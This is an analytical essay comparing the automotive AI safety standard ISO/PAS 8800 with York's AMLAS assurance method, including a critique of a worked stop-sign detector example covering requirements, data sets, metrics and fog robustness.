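The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that suggested legal liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Similar fears may keep other companies from publishing safety cases. Borg and colleagues released the code, the data and the safety case for others to extend. They suggested trying SMIRK in other simulators and in a wider ODD, and planned to use it to study deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems.

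### Compatibility and common origin

Borg and colleagues conclude that ISO 21448 and AMLAS are "compatible and complementary". ISO 21448 kept the team focused on the whole system of sensors, algorithms and brakes, and AMLAS specified what evidence to produce for the machine-learning part. Both processes are iterative, so the engineers could return to the requirements when a test exposed a weakness.

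The study tested this compatibility only in part. The team built the scenarios by systematically combining known factors, with small random variations in some tests, and left automated searches for weaknesses to later work. The study therefore did little to test the part of ISO 21448 that deals with unknown hazards, and it could not test monitoring in the field because SMIRK has never been in a real car.

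Compatibility also does not show that one document influenced the other. The SMIRK team used the kind of hazard analysis found in ISO 26262, and it fitted AMLAS equally well, although ISO first published that standard in 2011, too early for AMLAS to have influenced it. AMLAS fits ISO 21448 at least partly because York intended developers to use it alongside ISO/PAS 21448. The team's need for both documents is, if anything, slight evidence that ISO did not borrow from AMLAS, since the team would have had less reason to use AMLAS if ISO had adopted York's method for machine learning.

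## ISO/PAS 8800 compared with AMLAS clause by clause

ISO/PAS 8800 is closer in purpose to AMLAS than any other car standard. Under both documents, a team takes safety requirements that other engineers have assigned to a learnt component and builds an argument that the component meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 is 172 pages long, whereas ISO 21448 gives guidance on machine learning only in an annex.

ISO/PAS 8800 has the wider scope. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this controller, but ISO 21448 does not, because it covers functions that depend on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings.

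ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, but its free preview contains the contents list, foreword and introduction. Summaries by engineers at two chip companies cover some of the rest: *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, Qualcomm, 2026) and *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026). Together, the preview and the two papers show which topics ISO/PAS 8800 covers and how they connect, but not the exact wording of most requirements.

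### The AI safety life cycle

Clause 7 sets out a life cycle based on the V-model, in which engineers work down from requirements to detailed design and then test their way back up. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the engineers begin with the assurance argument and the safety requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and develop the model. They test the model, the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, and the AI system as a whole. Finally, they check that the requirements achieve their purpose once the AI system is part of the larger vehicle system. Monitoring continues after release, and the team may return to an earlier stage if a problem arises at any point.

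This is nearly the order of the six AMLAS stages. Priyadershi and colleagues built a seven-stage life cycle from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and AMLAS, and five of its stages correspond to the first five in AMLAS. The similar order is poor evidence of borrowing, because a team can't collect suitable data before it has requirements or test a model before training it.

The table compares the contents of ISO/PAS 8800 with those of the 2021 version of AMLAS. "Reframed" means that both documents serve the same purpose in different forms, whether or not the committee borrowed from York. "Added" marks material in ISO/PAS 8800 with little or no counterpart in AMLAS, and "absent" marks something AMLAS requires but ISO/PAS 8800 does not.

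| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nearest part of AMLAS | Comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 8 and Annex B: assurance arguments, with an example | Argument patterns in all six stages | Reframed | Preview; August 2024 draft |
| Clause 9: deriving AI safety requirements | Stages 1 and 2 | Close match | Preview; Abbaspour and colleagues |
| Clause 10: choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures | Stage 4, and error tolerance in stage 6 | Reframed | Preview only |
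| Clause 11: data | Stage 3 | Close match, with safety analysis and maintenance of data sets added | Preview; both summaries |
| Clause 12: verification and validation | Stage 5, and integration tests in stage 6 | Close match | Preview; Abbaspour and colleagues |
| Clause 13: safety analysis of the AI system | Feedback loop and log of erroneous behaviour | Added | Preview; both summaries |
| Clause 14: measures during operation | Part of stage 6 | Mostly added | Preview; both summaries |
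| Clause 15: confidence in AI frameworks and tools | Record of software used, in the stage 4 log | Mostly added | Preview only |
| No equivalent requirement | Filling in a set argument pattern at every stage | Absent | Preview |

The comparisons for clauses 10 and 15 are the least certain because they are based on headings. Although clause 12 is rated a "close match", ISO/PAS 8800 may lack an important AMLAS rule, one of its more distinctive, that the team must hide the verification data from the developers. No such rule appears in the preview or the two summaries of ISO/PAS 8800, and checking for one would require the full text of clauses 11 and 12.

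### From a root cause to a hazard

Clause 6.7 contains a causal model that has no equivalent in AMLAS. In its main steps, which Priyadershi and colleagues quote, an "AI triggering condition" activates a fault or a functional insufficiency in an AI component. This causes an AI error, which can spread through the AI system and lead the vehicle to behave dangerously.

Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on very few night-time images. The shortage of data is the root cause, and the detector's weakness in the dark is a functional insufficiency. An unlit road is the triggering condition, and the AI error is a missing bounding box. The car may then fail to brake, unless the tracking software has kept a record of the pedestrian from an earlier frame. The engineers could prevent this failure by collecting more images at night or by improving the tracker.

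Clause 13 requires the safety analysis to identify AI errors, faults and insufficiencies, which makes the model binding. AMLAS covers parts of the same chain in stages 1 and 6, but it has no separate analysis that traces each error to its cause. The committee could draw on ISO's own work for this rather than York's, since "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" are terms from ISO 21448.

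The NVIDIA study offers a rough check on this difference. It derives 19 criteria from AMLAS and the three ISO documents for the explanations of a model's behaviour that a safety case needs. It gives sources for 11 of these, which cover hazard identification, monitoring and incident investigation. Nine of the 11 cite ISO/PAS 8800 and four cite AMLAS, and all four also cite ISO/PAS 8800. The five that cite ISO/PAS 8800 but not AMLAS concern matters such as telling a root cause from a symptom and updating the assurance case after an incident. This fits the "added" labels for clauses 13 and 14, although the study was not designed to compare the two documents and infers some of its criteria from what the clauses imply.

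Their experiment also shows how hard it can be to find the causes. The team disturbed the images in 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, including brightness, fog and rain. It then used several methods to explain why a driving model's planned path changed. One popular method, SHAP, ranks a model's input features by how much they contributed to an output. In one failure caused by a change in brightness, SHAP ranked brightness eighth. Even an accurate ranking would not show what causes what.

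A structural causal model does have such arrows. Engineers can use it to estimate the effect of an intervention as E[*Y* | do(*X* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0)], where *Y* is the deviation from the planned path, *X* is the severity of the disturbance, and "do" means that the engineers set *X* instead of observing it. The team's fitted model contained a path from disturbance to deviation for only three of the seven disturbances at the main statistical threshold, and for a fourth at a looser one. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. When the team tried to infer the root cause from the later signals, it was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

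Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a safety case needs causal methods for hazard identification, data management and incident investigation. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on reading ISO's "cause and effect" in a strict statistical sense. Engineers can also draw a causal chain by hand, for example as a fault tree, which Abbaspour and colleagues list among the recommended analysis methods. A hand-drawn tree has the causal arrows that clause 13 calls for, but it can still show the wrong cause, as the fitted model can.

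### Faults and insufficiencies

The same missing bounding box could also result from a hardware fault that corrupts one of the numbers the detector stores in memory. ISO/PAS 8800 handles this case by adapting ISO 26262, and handles the detector's weakness in the dark by extending ISO 21448. AMLAS does not separate failures by cause, and its argument is about whether the component meets its requirements.

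For a car maker that already works under both ISO standards, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the first step as deciding which parts of a system can stay under ISO 26262 unchanged and which need the adapted version. A system without complex sensors may need only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, while one with cameras or radar also needs ISO 21448.

Annex C lists the gaps in ISO 26262 when it is applied to machine learning, and Annex F covers how to identify software units inside a neural network. Under ISO 26262, engineers are supposed to divide software into units and test them, but a neural network has no obvious units. York did not have to address this problem because AMLAS does not have to fit an existing standard for conventional software.

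Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show that the two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, can lead to different assessments of the same situation. ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Events with low ratings are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures. The team analysed a feature for hands-off driving on motorways, which the car might wrongly offer on a nearby road that it mistook for the motorway. Under ISO 26262 this was rated QM because the driver remains responsible, but an analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that could cause severe injury and that the driver could not always control.

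A team that looked only at the QM label would have had no reason to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the software that recognises motorways. AMLAS would not have prevented this mistake either, because its first stage covers only hazards that the system's safety engineers have already identified.

### Arguments without compulsory patterns

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument. According to ISO's contents list, the clause covers the context of the argument, categories of evidence and how to evaluate the result. The example argument is in Annex B, which is informative, not mandatory, so a manufacturer can conform with an argument that is structured differently. AMLAS users have less freedom because every stage has its own argument pattern.

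ISO/PAS 8800 gets its uniformity from work products. Each of clauses 7 to 15 begins with objectives and ends with a list of the work products that the team must deliver. These resemble the 34 lettered artefacts in AMLAS, but AMLAS also provides argument patterns that link the artefacts to claims. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer has to make that link in its own argument. This may suit a company with an established style of safety case, but it gives less help to one that has never written a safety case.

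Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. A quantitative test result might be that a detector misses 3% of the pedestrians in a data set. The team also has to argue qualitatively that the data set represents the roads where the car will drive, because a test score alone can't establish that. AMLAS's verification stage combines the two in much the same way.

### Requirements for data

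Clause 11, which is 15 pages long, overlaps considerably with stage 3 of AMLAS. In both, the team derives data requirements from the safety requirements, creates the data set and then verifies it. Priyadershi and colleagues name completeness and representativeness as two of the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800. Completeness is also one of York's four criteria, while representativeness covers some of what York calls relevance and balance. Since the York criteria date from 2019 and use ordinary words, this overlap could have arisen without AMLAS.

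ISO/PAS 8800 goes further than AMLAS in tracing requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues say it emphasises two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding data requirements. If a team relaxes the rule for labelling half-hidden pedestrians, it should be able to find every safety requirement the change affects. The justification of data requirements that AMLAS calls for would contain much of the same information.

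The largest addition in Clause 11 is a safety analysis of the data set, which takes up six of the clause's 15 pages. The team looks for shortcomings in the data that could affect safety and proposes countermeasures. Under AMLAS, the team checks whether the data meet the requirements it wrote. A separate analysis could also reveal gaps in those requirements, such as not specifying images taken through a dirty windscreen. Clause 11 also applies to unsupervised and semi-supervised learning, where all or some of the examples have no labels, while AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning.

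### Re-evaluation in service

Chen and colleagues criticised AMLAS for concentrating on development. This criticism applies less to ISO/PAS 8800, whose nine-page clause on operation covers collecting data from vehicles in use, evaluating new risks, choosing countermeasures and preventing misuse. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that if the manufacturer changes an AI system, the system needs new approval before it returns to the road.

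Clause 14.5 adds periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, which can become false even if the model has not changed. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its training images cover every common type of road user, and then a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular. The detector still performs as it did in the original tests, but the claim about the images is no longer true. Monitoring whether the detector meets its old requirements might not reveal this.

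The 2021 version of AMLAS requires monitoring of the assumptions behind the model, but gives no comparable process for reviewing the whole argument. York's later distinction between online and offline monitoring brings AMLAS closer to clause 14, but Paterson and colleagues published it after ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 is an earlier precedent. Since 2020, it has required manufacturers to measure whether their safety cases still hold in service.

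Frequent updates will make re-approval demanding. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) expect the interval between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. A manufacturer on that schedule would have to repeat much of its verification several times a year, and the preview does not show how much earlier evidence ISO would let it reuse.

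### Why the committee set few detailed requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that it is impossible to specify in detail which process or product characteristics would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has a wide range of applications with different safety requirements and the state of the art is changing fast. It therefore concentrates on principles that help a manufacturer build an argument for its own project.

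Koopman kept UL 4600 free of prescribed methods for a similar reason. York could be more specific because AMLAS covers much less.

The contents list suggests that the ISO committee faced the same trade-off. Clause 9.4 gives the general method for deriving safety requirements in about three pages. A further ten pages deal with supervised learning alone, including how to define the range of inputs and set thresholds. The example argument in Annex B was also for supervised learning, at least in ISO's draft of August 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore most detailed on the type of machine learning that AMLAS covers.

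Joyce and colleagues at the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs see ISO/PAS 8800's emphasis on argument as a strength. They say the standard addresses AI directly instead of patching a conventional standard, and they recommend it as an interim measure in industries such as aerospace and rail. The drawback of this flexibility is that two manufacturers could conform with quite different amounts of evidence. An assessor would have to judge whether each argument was good enough, as under UL 4600.

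### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry, is one of two other ISO documents with a documented connection to ISO/PAS 8800. Simkin's slides from 2023 describe its scope as "properties, related risk factors, available methods and processes". ISO's original proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 begins in similar terms, with "safety-related properties and risk factors". AMLAS does not frame its subject this way, so the resemblance suggests that the project started from the technical report.

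TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level depends on the task the AI performs. The technology class depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe. In Class I, existing standards are enough, and for a car that could mean ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses a simpler test instead of these levels and classes, which is whether engineers can foresee placing safety requirements on the AI. That happens when AI performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism, for example by checking another component's output. ISO notes that these uses correspond to levels A1, A2 and C in the technical report, so a team can still use the levels to help identify requirements. AMLAS has no classification scheme either, and its starting point is similar. It covers a component when the team assigns that component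 some of the system's safety requirements.

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the committee adapted from TR 5469 the general framework for safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in AI development frameworks, and redundant architectures. These topics reappear in Annex D, clause 12.5.5, clause 15.4 and Annex G. Much of the material in clause 15 that AMLAS lacks therefore has an acknowledged source in TR 5469.

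ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems, was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Its Annex B, which Simkin lists as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems", applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises ideas from that annex with those in ISO 21448, so an idea that appears in both TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 could have come from either committee. TS 5083 is also one place a manufacturer can look for the hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out.

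### Who breaks down the risk target?

ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS both exclude hazard and risk analysis because engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle. This is sensible in principle, since nobody can judge the danger of missing a pedestrian without knowing how fast the car is going and whether another sensor might detect the pedestrian. But it leaves open how to turn an acceptable risk for the vehicle into a numerical requirement for the pedestrian detector.

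Engineers who worked on BMW's system for driving in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, which doesn't require the driver to watch the road, have objected to this gap. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) say ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's risk target into error rates or similar measures and assigned them to the AI component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to explain how to do this, but the paper argues that neither provides a usable method for cars that drive without supervision, and that ISO 21448 remains vague.

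A lane-keeping system might be acceptable if it fails once in 1,000 hours, because a watching driver can usually correct the steering, and a manufacturer can measure that rate in road tests. Without a watching driver, the acceptable rate is far lower, and measuring it in road tests would take too long.

Werling and colleagues propose calculating the vehicle's risk from tests of its parts. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited data, the engineers estimate the sensors' failure probabilities as *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that the car does not react is

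*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 91,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

A team could also run the calculation backwards to find the allowable miss rate for each sensor, which is an input to both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800. If the vehicle is allowed to fail to react in one of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the three sensors are equally good, each sensor can miss about 18 pedestrians in 10,000.

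The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain made two sensors fail together once in every 10,000 encounters, the car's failure probability would be about ten times higher than calculated. Werling and colleagues recognise that this assumption is for a first analysis, and their full method uses simulation to account for uncertainty in the system and its environment. They are promoting their own framework, but it builds on ISO/PAS 8800, so they have little reason to exaggerate the standard's faults.

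Qualcomm's worked example of clause 9 shows the same gap. Abbaspour and colleagues start with a requirement that the car use diverse sensors to stay within its operational design domain, then refine it using a safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and safety properties such as robustness and reliability. Two of the resulting requirements are that accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, and that the software must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence falls below 0.80. A team following stage 2 of AMLAS would write the robustness requirement in much the same way.

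The example does not derive these figures from a risk target, and two of them are hard to reconcile. The software must classify its location correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time.

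Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target for the vehicle of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The vehicle could then meet its target only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 led to an undesired event. The example contains no evidence for such a ratio. Its solution is to test the system, estimate the risk and tighten the thresholds until the risk is low enough. That could work for a feature with a driver, but it again raises the problem of how much testing is needed to confirm a very low rate.

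Werling and colleagues' objection therefore applies equally to AMLAS, which also takes its risk targets as given. The shared assumption is not evidence of borrowing, because both documents cover components and there is an ordinary engineering reason to leave the vehicle's targets to someone else.

### Annex B and the bibliography

The text of ISO/PAS 8800 most closely resembles York's work in Annex B. ISO's August 2024 draft of the annex contains an "Assurance argument pattern for supervised machine learning" and examples of assurance claim points, which mark where an argument needs further grounds for confidence. The draft attaches one to an assumption, one to a strategy and one to a piece of evidence. AMLAS also combines argument patterns with assurance claim points.

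But both features are part of GSN, so the committee could have taken them from the published GSN standard. The draft's labels also differ slightly from York's, using "E5" for an item of evidence where AMLAS and GSN would use "Sn" for a solution. Annex B is therefore good evidence that York's general safety-case work reached ISO/PAS 8800, but weaker evidence that AMLAS did.

York had also published argument patterns for machine learning before AMLAS. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and three colleagues, presented reusable arguments for the safety of learnt components, and all five later worked on AMLAS. A committee member who knew that paper could have proposed a pattern for the annex without the 2021 guidance.

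Simon Burton, the convenor, is another possible source. Paterson and colleagues describe a paper in which he and others set out an argument for a function based on supervised learning and examined how uncertainty affects confidence in it. This is close to the subject of Annex B, and clause 9.5.2 covers deriving requirements "to manage uncertainty". AMLAS does not organise its requirements around uncertainty. Paterson and colleagues say that Burton's paper, like two others, lacks guidance on linking the argument to model development activities. AMLAS adds this link, which ISO/PAS 8800 largely leaves to the manufacturer.

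The same York paper makes the most direct claim of influence. It says AMLAS has supported guidance for the car industry, and a footnote names the committee draft of ISO/PAS 8800. The footnote leads to ISO's catalogue entry and does not identify a clause. All six authors were at York, and some may have known of a contribution that the published ISO document does not record. But "supported" could mean anything from one expert's comment to several pages of text.

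The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 lists related publications, all from ISO or its partner IEC, and does not mention York. The bibliography starts on page 167, after the free preview ends, so the public pages do not show whether it lists AMLAS, other York papers or the papers on machine-learning safety that Burton wrote before he joined York. A citation of AMLAS next to a specific clause would be much stronger evidence of York's influence than the similarities in the comparison table, while a citation of Burton's earlier work would suggest that some of the shared ideas came from industry.

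### The ISO 8800 series

Besides the full ISO 8800 series, plans for revising the document included a new specification in parts, for which ISO lists two abandoned preliminary projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* entered ISO's catalogue as a proposal on 3 March 2026, and ISO registered it as a project seven months later.

The scope of the new series gives the causal model more prominence. ISO's 2024 document addresses dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". The new series replaces this list with the single term "AI errors", the middle link in the chain from root cause to hazard.

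Part 2 will set out the life cycle, along with general requirements that do not depend on a particular technology or application. According to ISO, later parts can refine these for specific methods such as machine learning, and new parts could follow for other kinds of AI. This would partly resolve the difficulty that led the drafters to avoid detailed requirements in 2024, since a part on one method could be specific without constraining the others. A part on machine learning would also be the natural place for rules like those in AMLAS, such as hiding verification data from the developers.

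## ISO/PAS 8800 applied: a stop-sign detector, a battery estimator and a language model

ISO/PAS 8800 sets few detailed requirements, so manufacturers must work out what an adequate assurance argument looks like. In January 2025 BSI published a worked example applying the document to a component that finds stop signs in camera images. Richard Hawkins, AMLAS's lead author and a member of the British mirror committee, wrote the example.

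Hawkins covers only functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware faults to other processes. In his example, software first adjusts each camera image and can reject one that is too dark or too noisy. The machine-learning component draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object. A database combines these results with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the car.

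### Three safety requirements

The vehicle's safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. They then consider how many signs it will meet, how many frames the camera takes of each, and how many detections the decision component needs before it acts. The car's speed and brakes determine how far away detection has to begin. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

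- The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, with a limit that Hawkins words ambiguously. Paterson and colleagues, who use the same example in their 2025 paper on AMLAS, state it clearly as a probability below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

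A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even a 1% limit would allow 1,080 false detections an hour on a road with no stop signs. The car can be safe only if later components filter out nearly all of them.

Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses, the car's speed or its braking rate, so readers cannot check the 95% or 80-metre figures. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no method for deriving such figures either, as Werling and colleagues objected.

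*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) is the study behind the pedestrian example in AMLAS. It assumes that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably, and concludes that the car needs about 50 metres to stop. At that rate the car would stop in 25 metres, since 50 metres is how far it would travel in the same three seconds without slowing down. The requirement is therefore more cautious than the assumed braking rate implies. Readers can discover this only because the study states its assumptions.

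### Ten frames in a row

A limit on errors per frame does not determine how often the car misses a sign completely. A short calculation, which is not in Hawkins's guide, shows how much depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 5% of frames and the car has ten frames in which to find it. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all ten is

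0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻¹³,

or about one in ten trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that a detector that misses one frame misses them all, the probability is 0.05, or one in 20. A car that met 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would then miss five of them on average. The detector meets the 95% requirement in both cases.

Real errors lie between these extremes. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than five metres in ten frames, so a branch that hides the sign in the first frame will probably still hide it in the tenth. But the University of York describes a classifier that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, almost identical frame.

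Even a small group of persistently difficult signs would account for most of the signs missed completely. If the detector missed the same 1% of signs in every frame and made independent errors on the rest, it could still average 95% but would miss about one sign in 100 completely.

The 2020 pedestrian study by Gauerhof and colleagues handles this better. It requires the detector to miss each pedestrian in no more than one in five frames of a sequence. This allows more errors overall than Hawkins's limit, but a detector that met it for every pedestrian could not miss one ten times in a row. Hawkins recognises that the system's architect can specify how many detections each sign needs, but his requirement omits that number.

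### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into a single measure for training and testing. The detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90.

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough, measured as intersection over union. Testers rank the reports by the detector's confidence and calculate precision *p* at each level of recall *r*. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

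AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*.

The mean is an average over the classes of object, so for stop signs alone it equals the average precision of that one class.

Average precision reflects missed signs, false reports and badly placed boxes, but a detector can reach 0.90 and still violate any of the three requirements. For example, a detector that finds 92% of the signs and makes no false reports has an average precision of 0.92, which passes, but it misses 8% of the signs when the limit is 5%.

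Another detector might find every sign in 1,000 frames that contain one each, and report 50 false signs in 1,000 frames that contain none. If the false reports are spread evenly through the ranking, its average precision is about 0.95. It also passes, although its false-report rate of 5% is five times the limit.

The position requirement can fail too. If a box is 10% too small in both dimensions and lies inside the true one, the overlap is 0.81, which many tests would accept. But a car that judged distance from the sign's apparent size would estimate that a sign 80 metres away was almost 89 metres away.

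Hawkins acknowledges that designers need to understand how the separate measures combine, and asks them to justify the 0.90 threshold. For position, they must show that a box that overlaps too little to meet the threshold also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This is backwards, because the safety argument needs evidence that a detector that breaks the limit will fail the threshold. Hawkins's test would show only that the threshold is no stricter than necessary. Paterson and colleagues make the same mistake.

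York's own guidance warns against this approach. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues say that relying too much on one measure may produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria but behaves in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, but they use one themselves. A team could avoid the problem by testing all three requirements separately and using the combined score only to compare the detectors that pass.

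### German images for British roads

The detector must also keep its score of at least 0.90 in difficult conditions. Hawkins gives a simplified list of these.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

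He then writes five data requirements under York's four criteria. Most have a close counterpart in the 2020 pedestrian study.

| Criterion | Stop-sign example, 2025 | Pedestrian study, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's camera (DR1); signs are of types found on UK roads (DR2) | Images match the car's sensors and their position; crossings are of types found on UK roads |
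| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3) | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% too large |
| Balance | Equal numbers of samples for each sign in the British regulations (DR4) | Comparable numbers for each class and feature |
| Completeness | Samples for every viable combination of the listed conditions (DR5) | A sufficient range of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, obstructions and system failures |

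The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. The team reserves 20% of each class for internal testing. Hawkins accepts a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The team removes signs that British drivers would not meet, trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their bounding boxes. To balance the classes, it merges rare warnings about particular animals into one class and uses fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs.

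These checks do not fully support the requirements. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones, and the British regulations define far more than 43 signs. Merging the animal warnings evens out the counts without giving the detector more examples of each warning. Hawkins also does not mention that Germans drive on the right, so roadside signs will often appear on the opposite side of the image from where a British car would see them.

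Completeness is harder still because the six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes. The data set has fewer images than that, so it can't cover every combination. Some combinations are not viable, and the team adds artificial images where it finds gaps, such as too few examples of heavy rain. It uses simple formulas to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and checks a sample of the AI-generated images. For the rarest conditions, the evidence may depend more on the quality of the simulation than on photographs.

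For the detector, Hawkins chooses YOLO, a widely used type of neural network also used in the Swedish SMIRK study. Training starts from a network taken from an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing power. To help the detector cope with unfamiliar scenes, the developers blend pairs of training images and vary the size of the training steps. They train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false reports. Hawkins plots mean average precision to find this balance, but that measure cannot show it because it merges both kinds of error into one number. Paterson and colleagues compare the two kinds of error directly.

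### How much fog is 0.5?

People who took no part in development create the verification data. The data include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog is a particular concern with this car's sensors, and Hawkins wants to show that the detector detects signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver.

He uses a York method for this. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, add haze to an image by changing each pixel value *x* to

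*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*,

where *C* is the colour of the haze and *ε* runs from 0, for the original image, to 1, for a blank one. At 0.5, every pixel is halfway to the colour of the haze and the image has lost half its contrast. In Hawkins's example, the chosen detector keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to that level.

Engineers need the distance to the sign to convert this figure into a visibility on the road, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In a standard model of uniform fog, *ε* = 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *d* is the distance to the sign and *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. For a sign 80 metres away, *ε* = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, *ε* is about 0.91, far above the level the detector can tolerate.

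The guide does not include this conversion, and Hawkins does not link 0.5 to the low, medium and high fog in his list or compare the detector with human drivers. The test therefore does not show that the detector meets its robustness requirement. Hawkins sensibly suggests responding to such a result by renegotiating the requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog.

It is also doubtful that anyone ran this test on a real stop-sign detector. Hawkins presents the graph as a result for "Model 3b", while Paterson and colleagues call a similar graph in the AMLAS paper an "illustrative example". DeepCert's experiments include a model 3B, but that model classifies seven speed-limit signs in small images and does not draw boxes. The shared name is not enough to establish that Hawkins's graph came from it.

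Those experiments do show why such tests are useful. Paterson and colleagues found that model 3A was more accurate than 3B without haze, at 98.8% against 98.4%, but that 3B was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze, but only because both models assigned a completely blank image to that class.

DeepCert can look for the haze level at which a model fails by testing or by formal proof. Testing starts at a haze level of 0.5, moves higher if the model is right or lower if it is wrong, and keeps halving the interval. This is fast but can miss failures at lower levels. In one test, a model appeared to recognise a truck in a picture from a general image collection up to a haze level of 0.365. Formal analysis showed that the model had already failed at 0.072, then recovered before failing again.

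The DeepCert team used formal analysis only on simple networks, with 30 images in each of two case studies. For a detector like YOLO, the analysis would also have to cover the position of the bounding boxes, and Paterson and colleagues recommend a different technique for that in the AMLAS paper. A company following Hawkins's example should therefore expect DeepCert to provide test results for its detector and should not count on a proof.

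### AMLAS under ISO headings

Hawkins organises his guide by the phases of ISO/PAS 8800 and lists the requirements and work products for each, but much of the method comes from AMLAS. ISO requires the team to identify safety-related properties of the data, and Hawkins uses York's four criteria to do this. His summary of the ISO requirements refers to training and validation data sets, but in the example he divides the data into development, internal test and verification sets, as AMLAS does.

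He also builds the assurance argument in five fragments, covering the allocated safety requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, model development and verification. These fragments follow the order of the first five argument patterns in AMLAS. No fragment covers deployment, the last AMLAS stage.

Independent verification may be another addition from York. Hawkins says people outside the development team should create the verification data, but independence is not among the ISO requirements he lists for that phase. His guide does not cover every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so the full document could still require it.

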